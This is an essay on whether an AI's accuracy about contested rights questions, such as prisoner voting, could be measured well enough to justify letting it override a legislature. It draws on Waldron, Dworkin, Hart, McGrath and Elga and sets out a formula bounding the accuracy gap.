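# Can accuracy about contested rights questions be measured?

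## Who should have the last word on rights, and why accuracy matters

Most democracies have a written list of individual rights and must decide who settles disagreements about what those rights require. In the United States and Canada, judges may refuse to apply a statute they find incompatible with a protected right. In the United Kingdom, judges may declare a statute incompatible, but it stays in force unless Parliament changes it. Some people now argue that an artificial intelligence should be able to override a legislature on questions of rights if its judgments on them are more accurate than the legislature's.

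That argument depends on someone showing, by measurement, that the AI is right more often on contested rights questions. These are questions about what a right requires on which informed people who take rights seriously disagree in good faith. Nobody has a list of the correct answers to them.

### Prisoners and the vote

One contested rights question is whether a state may deny the vote to people serving prison sentences. The United Kingdom does so under section 3 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, which bars convicted prisoners from voting while they are in custody, with small exceptions such as people jailed for contempt of court or unpaid fines. The substance of the rule dates from the Forfeiture Act 1870. John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged it in the English courts and lost, largely because the judges thought Parliament should decide the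 matter. He then took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights.

In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held by twelve votes to five that the United Kingdom's ban on voting by convicted prisoners violated the Convention's guarantee of free elections. The majority accepted that states have wide latitude in this area, and did not reject the government's stated aims of preventing crime and encouraging civic responsibility. They objected that the ban took the vote from some 48,000 people regardless of the length of their sentence or the gravity of their offence. They also found no evidence that Parliament had ever substantively debated whether the ban was still justified.

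The five dissenters thought that the court should not tell parliaments how to debate, and said that their own opinion on whether prisoners should vote "matters little". They also saw little European consensus to enforce. A survey by the British government had counted eighteen countries that let all prisoners vote, thirteen that let none vote, and twelve that let some vote.

On 10 February 2011 British MPs held the debate that the court had found missing. They voted 234 to 22 to support the existing ban and declare that such decisions "should be a matter for democratically-elected lawmakers", as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Hora v. the United Kingdom* (2025). The margin is a poor guide to what the whole House thought, because well under half of the 650 members voted. The vote was not binding, and BBC News reported in *MPs reject prisoner votes plan* that ministers and Labour's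 shadow cabinet had been told to abstain.

After the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a rule barring every prisoner from voting, Parliament replaced it with one that barred only those serving two years or more. The court struck that down too, by five votes to four, in *Sauvé v. Canada (Chief Electoral Officer)* (2002). The government had conceded that the law limited the right to vote, so the judges only had to decide whether the limit was justified in a free and democratic society.

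Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, called for "not deference, but careful examination" and found no rational connection between denying prisoners the vote and teaching respect for the law. She wrote that courts had to protect the franchise from "the shifting winds of public opinion and electoral interests" (quoted in the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Sauve v Canada 2002 limits on voting rights for prisoners*, 2010). The four dissenters replied that the case depended on philosophical, political and social considerations not capable of "scientific proof". They argued that preferring one reasonable political philosophy does not disprove another.

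The dispute is still open. In 2020 the Scottish Parliament gave prisoners serving twelve months or less the vote in Scottish parliamentary and local elections, but the ban remained for House of Commons elections. In September 2025 the Strasbourg judges found no violation in the case of Michael Hora, who was serving an indeterminate sentence for rape and could not vote in the 2019 general election. Graham (2025) argues in *Hora v the United Kingdom* that *Hirst* still stands. The judges examined only Hora's situation and declined to examine the Act, so a prisoner with a shorter sentence for a lesser offence might still win.

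### Waldron's case for the legislature

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that legislatures should settle disputes of this kind. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, directs his argument at "strong" judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or make it a dead letter. He does not claim that courts should never have this power. His argument holds for a society that meets four conditions:

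1. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order, including a legislature elected by universal adult suffrage.
2. Its courts are also in reasonably good order, and are independent and unelected.
3. Most of its members and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. Those same people disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what the commitment to rights amounts to.

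The last two conditions have to be read together. Waldron imagines two groups who both care about rights but disagree about what the right in question demands, whereas defenders of judicial review often imagine a court protecting rights from people who do not care about them. On Waldron's account, a vote in the legislature and a vote among judges are two ways of settling the same disagreement.

Waldron sorts the reasons for choosing between them into two kinds. An outcome-related reason favours a procedure because it is more likely to reach the right answer. A process-related reason favours letting a particular person or group decide, whatever the right answer is. He gives the example of a parent on a bus, who is entitled to decide whether to discipline a misbehaving child even if a passenger in the next seat would probably decide better. In politics, the main process-related reason is that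 each person subject to a law has a claim to an equal say in making it.

Waldron concludes that outcome-related reasons are "at best inconclusive". People credit courts with three advantages: they see real individuals, they work from the text of a bill of rights, and they give reasons. Waldron replies that by the time a case reaches a supreme court, the focus has mostly shifted from the individual to an abstract issue. He adds that working from a text leads judges into arguments about interpretation, and that the reasons they give are largely about precedent and their own authority to decide.

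Waldron's main example is abortion. He finds only a few paragraphs on the moral questions in the fifty or so pages of *Roe v. Wade*, the United States Supreme Court's 1973 decision. The House of Commons debate in 1966 covered them in about a hundred pages of the official record, and opponents of the abortion bill praised the quality of the debate. Because Waldron compares one debate he admires with one judgment he does not, the example shows that legislators can reason well about rights but is much weaker evidence of how often they do. His argument requires only that neither courts nor legislatures are clearly better at it.

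Waldron argues that nearly all the process-related reasons favour the legislature. Judges, like legislators, settle their disagreements by majority vote, as the five-to-four split in *Sauvé* illustrates, but judges are unelected. A citizen on the losing side can ask, in Waldron's words, "How dare they exclude my say". Since he finds that courts and legislatures do roughly equally well on outcomes, he concludes that the legislature should have the last word.

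Prisoner voting is an awkward case for Waldron because the people whose right is in dispute have no vote for the legislature that decides it. Hirst's lawyers complained that the elected were choosing the electorate. Waldron's first condition requires "universal adult suffrage", and whether a country that excludes prisoners has it is nearly the same question as the one in dispute. A supporter of the prisoners can therefore use the argument from equal voice against Parliament. This weakens the process half of Waldron's case here, but it doesn't show which answer about the ban is correct.

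### What a more accurate AI would change

In assessing outcomes, Waldron compares two human institutions, courts and legislatures, whose faults offset each other. He says courts are attached to precedent, worry about their own legitimacy, and depend on whichever cases litigants bring. These faults come from the way courts work, and an AI need not have any of them, though it may well have others. If an AI reached the right answer clearly more often than a legislature, the first half of Waldron's conclusion, that outcome-related reasons are inconclusive, would no longer hold.

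Suppose, for illustration, that the legislature is right about sixty of a hundred contested laws, the AI is right about eighty-five, and the AI's verdict prevails wherever they differ. The society then gets eighty-five correct answers instead of sixty. The gain always equals the difference between the two accuracy figures, however often the AI and the legislature agree. Each of the twenty-five additional correct answers protects either a right that someone would otherwise have lost or a legitimate law that would otherwise have been overridden by a mistaken claim of right.

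This would not by itself give the AI the right to decide. The passenger on the bus may be the better judge and still have no standing to decide. But Waldron also holds that a wrong answer about rights means somebody's rights are violated, so outcomes matter a great deal. He could avoid weighing accuracy against equal voice because he found so little on the accuracy side. He would have to weigh them if the gap in accuracy were twenty-five in a hundred. Anyone who thinks that only outcome-related reasons are worth considering, as Waldron reports the philosopher Joseph Raz does, would have to conclude that the AI should decide.

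A great deal depends on the figures of sixty and eighty-five, and it is hard to see where either could come from. Political scientists have met the same difficulty with courts. In *In Defense of Judicial Review*, Doherty and Pevnick consider comparing countries with and without judicial review to see which protect rights better. Isolating the effect of the courts would be hard enough. A more basic problem is that scoring the countries requires a correct theory of rights, and people who agreed on that theory would have little left to argue about. Doherty and Pevnick instead examine the incentives that judges and legislators face, which lets them argue about reliability without having to measure it.

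### Two constraints on any argument from accuracy

Waldron's essay contains two tests that a case for the AI would have to pass. He wrote them with courts in mind, but neither depends on the judge being human.

The first concerns the intuitive rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights. Waldron says that this "will not do", because whether the law violates rights is exactly what people are disputing. Under this rule, those who think the British ban violates rights will say that Parliament's decision does not stand, those who think it legitimate will say that it does, and the dispute will remain unresolved. A decision procedure has to end the controversy that made it necessary, a point that Waldron traces to Thomas Hobbes.

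A supporter of the AI can repair the rule by naming who decides whether there is a violation, so that the legislature's decision stands unless the AI finds one. That version would settle disputes, but choosing the AI needs a justification, because a rule naming the Supreme Court, the bishops or the army would settle them equally well. The natural justification is that the AI is more accurate, and the second constraint governs what may count as evidence for that.

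Waldron argues that people on both sides of a dispute should be able to accept the reasons for adopting a procedure. In his example, if a procedure were chosen because it is more likely to give pro-choice results than pro-life ones, pro-life citizens would have no reason to respect it. Similarly, suppose an AI condemned the blanket ban on prisoner voting, as twelve of the seventeen judges in *Hirst* did, and its developers offered this as proof of its accuracy. This would persuade only people who already opposed the ban, because its supporters would take the same fact as proof that the AI makes mistakes.

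Waldron still allows some appeals to accuracy. He grants that people might choose the procedure most likely to reach the truth about rights "whatever that truth turns out to be", and he takes seriously Aileen Kavanagh's suggestion that general facts about how institutions decide could support such a choice. But he excludes evidence that assumes one side's answers are correct.

The demand for shared reasons may itself be too strict. People disagree about procedures as well as about rights, and the philosopher Thomas Christiano, whom Waldron quotes, warns of a regress in which each dispute over procedure calls for a higher procedure to settle it. Waldron answers that a society has to adopt some procedure anyway, so it has to consider the reasons for each, whether or not people agree on them. That is fair, but people may still not reach agreement. An argument from accuracy needs only evidence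 that a person could accept without first giving up their side of the dispute, though even this standard is hard to meet.

### Disagreement and truth

Even if informed and sincere people cannot agree whether prisoners must have the vote, there may still be a fact for an AI to be accurate about. Waldron writes that disagreement is "perfectly compatible with there being a truth of the matter about rights", although the opposite view might seem to help his case.

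Two doctors can disagree about what is killing a patient, each with good reasons, because the evidence is difficult, and one of them can still be right. Waldron borrows a similar explanation of disagreement from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that on many of the most important questions, conscientious people with full powers of reason will not reach the same conclusion even after free discussion. Rawls called the causes of this the burdens of judgment. They explain why people disagree without anyone being stupid or wicked, and they leave open whether anyone is correct.

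Some disputes about rights may still lack a single right answer. The dissenters in *Sauvé* came close to saying this when they wrote that there may be many reasonable ways to balance the right to vote against the aims of punishment. How many disputes are like this depends partly on which theory of moral truth is correct, and counting how many people hold each view cannot settle it.

Disagreement does take away the means of checking. The doctors can wait for a post-mortem examination, which does not depend on either doctor's opinion. Waldron qualifies his remark about truth by assuming that the truth about rights does not reveal itself in ways that nobody could reasonably deny. That qualification is minor for his purposes, but it is most of the problem for anyone hoping to measure accuracy.

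### What a test would need

Accuracy is the share of questions that a judge, whether a person, a court or a machine, answers correctly. Computing it requires knowing the correct answers, called the ground truth, independently of the judge being tested. In the medical case, the post-mortem provides the ground truth.

AI researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule for comparing models. A benchmark scores verdicts against an answer key, the set of labels that somebody has entered as correct. The score is calculated the same way whether or not the key matches the ground truth. For example, a key that follows the Supreme Court of Canada marks "no" as the correct answer to whether a state may bar prisoners serving two years or more from voting. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the key would mark "yes" as correct. An AI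 that gave the same answer throughout would gain or lose the point, even though nothing about prisoners or voting had changed.

Consistency is easier to test than accuracy because the test needs no answer key. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when only irrelevant features of a case change, such as the prisoner's name. An AI that opposed a ban on voting for a prisoner called John but supported it for one called Ahmed would be wrong in one of the two cases, and the tester would not need to know which. Passing the test does not show that a judge is accurate, since a judge who would let every prisoner vote and a judge who would let none vote are both consistent, but they cannot both be right.

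A test is valid if it measures what people say it measures. Suppose a developer builds an answer key from Strasbourg judgments and an AI matches nearly all of them. The score may be a valid measure of skill at predicting Strasbourg judges. Calling it accuracy about rights assumes that the judges were right, which the five dissenters in *Hirst* and the 234 MPs would deny. It also assumes that the judges were answering the question on the test. In *Hirst* they asked whether a blanket ban went beyond the latitude the Convention leaves to states, and a judge could think the ban unjust and still answer no.

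## What it would mean for a verdict on a disputed right to be accurate

Suppose one developer scores an AI against Strasbourg rulings and another scores it against an opinion poll. The same answer about prisoner voting could count as correct in one test and wrong in the other, without either developer having made an error, because they have chosen different standards for what makes an answer right. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several such standards. The choice among them affects what a test would measure, whether anyone could run it, and in some cases whether the legislature could ever be judged wrong.

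### Moral facts

Moral realists hold that a claim such as "slavery is unjust" reports a fact and is true if it gets the fact right. They also hold that at least some of these claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats these two commitments as the common ground among realists. Many realists add that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels, a stronger view that the same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls robust moral realism.

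If the robust realists are right, the judges in Strasbourg, the MPs and the whole British public could all be mistaken about whether the ban wrongs prisoners. A test against this standard would measure how often a judge's verdicts match the moral facts. Most people probably have this standard in mind when they imagine an AI that understands rights better than a legislature does.

Nobody can look up the moral facts, though. David Hume pointed out that a moral conclusion never follows from non-moral premises alone. Even if a government established exactly how losing the vote affects reoffending, people would still need a view about what voting is for before they could judge the ban.

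Waldron relies on this difficulty in a passage that Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, examines at length. Waldron argues that even if there are moral facts, nobody has an account of how to tell "which of two conflicting beliefs about the moral facts is more accurate", so judges who impose their beliefs on everyone else are acting arbitrarily. The legal philosopher Dale Smith replies that moral realists have offered plenty of accounts. A utilitarian, for example, would ask whether the ban increases or reduces total welfare. Waldron thinks utilitarians cannot show that their method leads to the truth. Smith objects that this is hard to tell apart from an attack on realism, but Waldron had set out to show only that the truth of realism makes no difference to the case for judicial review.

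There are many accounts of what makes a verdict on a disputed right accurate, and each would give a test designer a different answer key. But someone who thinks prisoners have a right to vote, even when letting them vote lowers total welfare, has no reason to accept the utilitarian's key.

### Ideal reflection

Constructivists think moral claims are true because of commitments people already have, not because of moral facts that exist independently of those commitments. They think philosophers can work out what the commitments require by describing a suitable point of view. One version uses an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, has a perfect imagination, and is entirely consistent and impartial. On this version, the ban on prisoner voting is wrong if such an observer would condemn it.

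A test would measure how well a judge predicts the results of ideal reflection. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that we have no way of knowing what those results would be. For instance, if the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, an ideal observer would have to know every consequence until the end of the universe. Smyth adds that disagreement among real people is no evidence about whether ideal observers would disagree.

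A tester could still recruit ordinary citizens, brief them thoroughly, let them hear from prisoners and victims, and record their verdicts after a month. The results would show what those citizens concluded under better conditions than most voters have, but not what they would have concluded after another month or with facts nobody had thought to give them.

Constructivists also disagree about whether reflection would lead everyone to the same moral conclusions. As *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains, some tie moral truth to each person's practical commitments, so it can vary from person to person. Christine Korsgaard argues that certain commitments come with being an agent at all and therefore bind everyone. David Velleman takes a position in between, in which people share a core of moral themes but can differ beyond it. If prisoner voting falls outside that core,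 a believer in retribution and a believer in equal citizenship could both reflect perfectly and still disagree. The test would then need a separate answer key for each person.

### The best reading of the law

*Hirst* and *Sauvé* were legal cases, so a tester might measure legal accuracy instead of moral truth. But the law may have no right answer in hard cases. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that this happens often. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and a community divided over whether a contract signed on a Sunday is sacrilegious. He argues that the contract may well be either valid or invalid, even if nobody can prove which.

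Dworkin's method starts with the law that everyone treats as settled. A lawyer looks for the political theory that best justifies that law, and then asks whether the theory supports the contract's validity better than its invalidity. Dworkin judges competing theories on two dimensions:

- **Fit** is how much of the settled law a person who held the theory would have enacted.
- **Political morality** breaks ties in fit, by favouring the theory that comes closer to capturing the rights people really have.

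According to his right-answer thesis, a developed legal system contains so much settled law that a tie in fit will be "so rare as to be exotic", and the second dimension makes questions without a right answer rarer still.

H. L. A. Hart had taken a different view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a child's electric toy car, because the people who made it never thought about toy cars or decided how much quiet to give up for children's play. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture, and said that whoever applies a rule in unclear cases has to choose.

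Hart made his strongest claim about very general standards, such as a requirement that an industry charge a "fair rate". He wrote that officials applying them cannot treat the question as having "one uniquely correct answer" and have to find a reasonable compromise between interests. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) quotes this as Hart's view of unclear cases in general, but in the chapter it concerns regulators who fill in such standards. It may well extend to rights, since the Canadian test of whether a limit is justified in a free and democratic society is at least as general as the "fair rate" standard.

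A question with no uniquely correct answer is indeterminate. The dissenters in *Sauvé* suggested that prisoner voting might be such a question when they said that the competing philosophies were not capable of scientific proof. Dworkin would say that a lack of proof does not make a question indeterminate. He attacks what he calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim can be true only if every rational person would have to accept it once all the physical and psychological facts are known.

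Dworkin's counterexample is a game in which players debate facts about David Copperfield that Dickens never stated. Players can argue over whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, and one answer may make better sense of the story even though nobody can prove it. But nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type A blood, so the players should say that question has no answer. Dworkin thinks legal disputes are usually like the one about the affair, because lawyers on each side have reasons that the other side recognises as reasons.

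This is a good reply to the dissenters because it shows that a question is not indeterminate merely because its answer cannot be proved. It does not show how many questions about rights have answers. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that courts frequently cannot decide a case by giving effect to what the law requires. Dworkin himself says that searching the law reports would not settle the matter, since other lawyers would dispute any example one scholar offered. Anyone trying to remove the indeterminate questions from a test would therefore face a dispute over which ones to remove.

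Legal accuracy still depends on moral truth. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, stresses that Dworkin's legal theory depends on most evaluative questions having a right answer. When two theories fit Canadian law equally well, and one of them forbids the two-year rule that the court struck down in *Sauvé*, the lawyer has to ask which theory is morally better. The tester then needs to know the right answer to that moral question, which testing for legal accuracy was supposed to make unnecessary.

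### Commitments and opinions

The legal philosopher Wil Waluchow argues in *On the Neutrality of Charter Reasoning* that judges applying a bill of rights should set aside their own moral convictions and rely on the community's fundamental moral commitments, as its constitution expresses them. On this view, a test of accuracy would measure how often verdicts follow from those commitments. Much of the evidence is public, since it consists of statutes, rulings and established practices, but somebody still has to interpret it. Bouchard (2025) explains in *Waluchow's constitutional morality and the artificial reason of the Common Law* that Waluchow gives this work to judges using the traditional methods of the common law.

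British commitments support both sides of the dispute over prisoner voting. The country has extended the vote to almost every adult, which suggests that it regards voting as part of being a citizen. But it has also kept prisoners from voting under a rule that goes back to 1870. If old statutes count as evidence of what a society is committed to, then Parliament has, since 1870, helped set the standard by which its own verdict on prisoner voting would be judged.

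The standard can also give badly wrong results, and might have counted abolitionists as mistaken in a society that had built its laws around slavery. Waluchow's defenders could answer that such a society often has deeper commitments, such as to equality, that condemn slavery. That is sometimes true, but it makes the morality of a verdict depend on whether the society happened to have such commitments.

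Current majority opinion is much easier to measure. A pollster asks a representative sample of adults whether prisoners should vote and counts the more popular answer as correct. The pollster has to decide whether to include prisoners, even though their standing as citizens is part of the dispute. The larger problem is that people usually claim a right when they want protection from a majority. On this standard, a prisoner could never truthfully say that most people were wrong about the ban, and the correct answer would change whenever the polls did.

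### When the legislature cannot be wrong

Some answer keys settle the dispute between the legislature and its critics before anyone has considered the prisoners. If the question is only what British statute law provides, Parliament is right by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of value added tax, whose rate is 20 per cent because Parliament enacted that the tax "shall be charged at the rate of 20 per cent". Likewise, section 3 of the 1983 Act determines who may vote. By this standard, an AI could match Parliament's accuracy but never exceed it.

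A key that copies the highest court has the opposite effect, because it counts the legislature as wrong every time the court strikes down a law. An AI that beat the legislature on this key would show that it agrees with judges, and people who want judges to have the last word could object that judges can already decide these questions. On a key taken from opinion polls, a referendum with full turnout could hardly be wrong, and a legislature would be wrong whenever it protected an unpopular group against the majority. Either an AI or a pollster could help correct what this key counts as mistakes.

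Under realism, ideal reflection and Dworkin's account of law, either side of a dispute can be mistaken. Dworkin allows that the majority and the dissent in a case may both be wrong. These are the standards under which a claim of superior accuracy would be interesting, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for any of them.

### Accuracy for relativists and expressivists

Relativists think moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or an outlook, so we can judge whether a verdict is accurate only after saying whose morality is in question. For example, some European countries let every prisoner vote and others let none. For a relativist, each group might be right by its own standards, and an AI would need to know which country it was judging.

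G. E. Moore thought that relativism made disagreement disappear. If a British minister means that the ban is right by British standards, and a critic abroad means that it is wrong by hers, they are talking about different things and both may be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* finds that the objection succeeds against relativists who want to keep moral knowledge. It is even more damaging to attempts to measure accuracy on contested rights questions, where the disagreement is usually within one country. If the truth is relative to each side's outlook, both sides are right and neither the AI nor the legislature can be more accurate than the other. If it is relative to the country as a whole, the relativist must determine the country's morality, and will end up using something like Waluchow's commitments or an opinion poll.

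Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes such as approval and condemnation rather than describe facts. They can still call a verdict accurate if they accept a minimal view of truth, as many philosophers do, on which calling a claim true is just another way of asserting it. An expressivist who says that the ban is wrong can then also say that it is true that the ban is wrong, and that an AI which condemns it is accurate.

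Under expressivism, an AI's score depends on who does the scoring. If an AI and a legislature differed on a hundred questions, an expressivist who shared most of the AI's attitudes might sincerely report that it was right on seventy of them, while another expressivist might report thirty. Each figure measures how far the AI agrees with the scorer. Expressivists can still criticise an AI for inconsistency or factual errors, and they can revise their own attitudes after an argument, but they have no neutral position from which to score the AI. Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Luccioni have drawn on disputes like these to question whether anyone can benchmark the ethics of an AI system.

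Error theorists think that moral claims are attempts to describe facts that do not exist. They must reject the claim that the ban violates prisoners' moral rights, but also the claim that prisoners morally deserve to lose the vote, so their view does not support Parliament's side.

### How large the accuracy gap can be

If each question has the form "Does this law violate a right?" and has one correct answer, yes or no, then the AI and the legislature are both right or both wrong when they agree, and exactly one of them is right when they disagree. This is true whatever standard determines the correct answer.

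Let *d* be the share of all questions on which they disagree, and let *r* be the share of those disputed questions on which the AI is right. Let *a* be the share of all questions on which they agree and are both right. Then:

- the AI's accuracy is *a* + *dr*
- the legislature's accuracy is *a* + *d*(1 − *r*)
- the accuracy gap, the first figure minus the second, is *d*(2*r* − 1).

The term *a* cancels out, so the questions on which the AI and the legislature agree don't affect the gap. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, the gap depends only on how often each is right about the other 100.

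| Disputed questions the AI gets right (of 100) | Disputed questions the legislature gets right | Accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −10 |
| 25 | 75 | −5 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | +2 |
| 75 | 25 | +5 |
| 100 | 0 | +10 |

The 90% agreement rate therefore limits the gap between the two but does not show which is better or how good either is, since they could both be right or both be wrong on all 900 questions on which they agree. The legal scholar Joshua Fischman has used disagreement among judges in a related way to set bounds on their errors.

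The formula also gives the minimum rate of disagreement that a gap in accuracy requires. In the earlier illustration, the AI answered 85 questions in a hundred correctly and the legislature 60. That 25-point gap is possible only if they disagree on at least a quarter of the questions. An AI that nearly always agrees with the legislature therefore cannot have an advantage that large, whatever one believes about morality.

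Mistakes in the answer key matter most where the two sides disagree. If a tester changes the key on a question where they agree, both scores move together and the gap stays the same. If the tester changes it on a disputed question, one side gains a point and the other loses one, so the gap moves by two questions, or 0.2 percentage points on a 1,000-question test. Even if the key were faultless on 900 of those questions, the comparison would depend entirely on the other 100, where people are likely to challenge it.

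### Questions without a single answer

Now suppose that 40 of the 100 disputed questions are indeterminate. Neither the AI nor the legislature has made a mistake on those 40, so only the other 60 can produce a gap between them, and it must lie between −6 and +6 points. (If the tester drops the 40 questions from the total, the limits are 60 out of 960, or 6.25 points.) In general, if *u* is the indeterminate share of the disputed questions, the gap can be no larger than *d*(1 − *u*) in either direction, which is zero when every disputed question is indeterminate.

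This narrowing weakens the argument that the AI should prevail because it is more accurate. On each of the 40 indeterminate questions, letting the AI override the legislature would replace one acceptable answer with another. The people who voted for the legislature would lose their say, and there would be no gain in accuracy to weigh against Waldron's process-related reasons.

The tester can use the narrower range only if people accept the figure of 40. A follower of Hart might put it higher, while a follower of Dworkin might put it close to zero and use the full range of ten points either way. Hart observed that even a vague standard such as a fair rate has clear extremes, with the difficult cases between them. Similarly, barring every prisoner from voting could be a plain mistake, as the majority in *Hirst* held, even if no fact determines whether the cut-off should be a sentence of twelve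 months, as in Scotland, or two years, as in the law that *Sauvé* struck down. The answer to "May a state bar prisoners from voting?" would then depend on how the tester had phrased the question.

### Agreeing on a measurement without agreeing on a standard

One could argue that none of this philosophy matters in practice. People measured temperature long before they agreed about what heat was, and a realist, a constructivist and a follower of Waluchow might likewise accept the same test of an AI, each for their own reasons.

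They can certainly agree on *d*, because anyone can count how often the AI and the legislature differ without knowing which answers are correct. If they differ on only 2% of questions, the AI can be at most two percentage points more accurate by any standard that gives each question one answer. Many people would think that gain too small to justify taking the final decision away from voters.

People who hold different standards might even agree on which institution is more accurate, depending on the scores. Suppose a tester scores the 100 disputed questions against three keys, and the AI is right on 70 according to the highest court, 64 according to citizens who have spent a month deliberating, and 38 according to an ordinary poll. The AI is then ahead by 4 points on the first key and 2.8 on the second, but behind by 2.4 on the third, so supporters of the different standards will disagree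 about which institution is more accurate. If the poll had also put the AI above 50, they could all have agreed that it was ahead, though not by how much.

So the objection is right in principle, but it depends on a good deal of luck, because the keys must all favour the same side on the questions where the standards are most likely to diverge. It also does not apply to anyone whose standard has no key. A robust realist, for example, can accept that the AI beat the legislature three times and still ask what courts, citizens and polls have to do with the moral facts.

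The comparison with temperature fails for a related reason. People with rival theories of heat agreed that boiling water was hotter than ice, so they could check a new thermometer against cases like that. Everyone in Waldron's imagined society would similarly agree that slavery violates rights, but the AI and the legislature would also give the same answer about slavery. That question is therefore one of the 900 that cancel out, and it can support the AI's case only if there is some further reason to think that a judge who is right about slavery is also more likely to be right about prisoners' right to vote.

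## Why checking a moral judge tends to go in a circle

To find out whether a judge who does well on easy cases also does well on hard ones, people normally check some of the hard ones. Contested rights questions have no equivalent of the post-mortem that settles a dispute between doctors, and several philosophers have argued that attempts to manage without one end up assuming what they set out to show. The argument has three premises:

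1. To credit a judge with accuracy, people need a track record, which means evidence that most of its past verdicts were correct.
2. To compile that record, somebody has to decide which verdicts were correct, and deciding this takes moral judgments.
3. On contested rights questions, those moral judgments are the ones in dispute.

The score therefore measures how often the judge agrees with the scorer. If a committee of MPs does the scoring, an MP who already trusts the committee may call the result accuracy, but the test gives her no new reason to trust the committee.

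### Experts whom nobody can identify

In 2008, the philosopher Sarah McGrath used an influential version of this argument to claim that people know much less about morality than they think. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, sets it out step by step. McGrath begins with an example in which you think a train leaves at a quarter past, your friend Alice thinks it leaves at half past, and you have no particular reason to think that the mistake is hers. You therefore don't know when the train leaves. McGrath thinks that most people are in the same position about the death penalty or abortion, because they have no more reason to suspect error in their opponents than in themselves.

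McGrath allows that a belief can survive disagreement if nearly everyone shares it or if the experts do. Expert agreement is why people can know that humans evolved even though many others deny it. Beliefs about contested moral questions don't have near-universal agreement. They could have expert support only if people could tell who the moral experts were, and McGrath says that this would take an "independent check" that is not itself seriously controversial. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained, but McGrath wrote that for moral vision "we possess no analogue to an eye exam", a line Nguyen quotes in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*.

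Sarah McGrath made the same point about shoemakers in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of a bioethics podcast hosted by Pierson and Gibert. Two cobblers may have rival theories of their craft, but customers can test their work by wearing the shoes. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, also have rival theories, but people have to use their own moral judgment to find out which of them is the more reliable guide.

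The argument still allows some kinds of superiority to be tested. McGrath distinguishes pure from impure moral deference. A student who accepts a historian's view of which Nazi was the worst defers impurely, because the historian knows more about what each one did. A man defers purely if he knows everything his wife knows about factory farming, sees nothing wrong with eating meat, and gives it up because she says it is wrong. Testers could check whether an AI is better than Parliament at judging how losing the vote affects reoffending, and it might be. But if everyone agreed on such facts and the AI still overruled Parliament, the country would be deferring to it purely.

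Pure deference strikes many people as odd, and McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, asks why. If there are moral facts, some people ought to be better than others at finding them. Relying on those people should then seem no stranger than relying on a geographer who says that Tartu is in Estonia, an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*. One explanation is that there are no moral facts to defer about. A milder one is that there may be moral experts, but nobody can pick them out without an independent check on their judgments.

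Cholbi (2007), in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, argues that people who need a moral expert cannot recognise one, because they don't know enough to tell whether the advice is correct. Asking the expert for reasons doesn't help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes the knowledge they lack. If this is right, a legislature with poor judgment about rights would have trouble recognising that an AI was correcting its mistakes.

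Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, adds that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, the expert must be a utilitarian. On that view, nobody could certify an AI as a moral expert without first settling the dispute between Singer and Korsgaard.

Nguyen objects that Cholbi divides people into complete novices and complete experts, when most are somewhere in between. He imagines a friend, Samantha, who needs only moments to reach conclusions that take him a month. If he has to decide today what to do about a student's plagiarism, he can sensibly take her word. He could also trust a friend with generally good judgment to spot racial insensitivity that he tends to miss.

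This is convincing about private advice. But an AI with power over a legislature needs what Nguyen calls a public license, a way of evaluating experts that all sides accept. He thinks no such license is possible for morality as long as people have to use their own moral sense to choose their experts. Conservatives and liberals would choose different experts, and a member of the Ku Klux Klan would probably choose one who made him morally worse.

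### Two friends who disagree about abortion

Comparing an AI's verdicts with a legislature's does not show which is more accurate, even over a long series of disagreements. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes a parallel case in which two friends judge the same long series of races and compare their verdicts without ever learning the results. Suppose you are one of the friends, and whenever you differ, you are 70% confident that you are right. After many disagreements you would be extremely confident that you had the better record, although you had learned only that the two of you often disagree. Elga says this would be absurd even if you had in fact judged the races much better.

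In many subjects, people avoid this circle by looking at evidence that doesn't depend on the disputed answer. For example, if two friends get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, each can consider how good the other has been at arithmetic in the past.

Elga then describes Ann and Beth, who come from opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann tries to set abortion aside and ask how good Beth's moral judgment is in general. The obvious evidence is what Beth thinks about related questions, such as whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these too, so she rates Beth as the worse judge, and Beth could rate Ann the same way.

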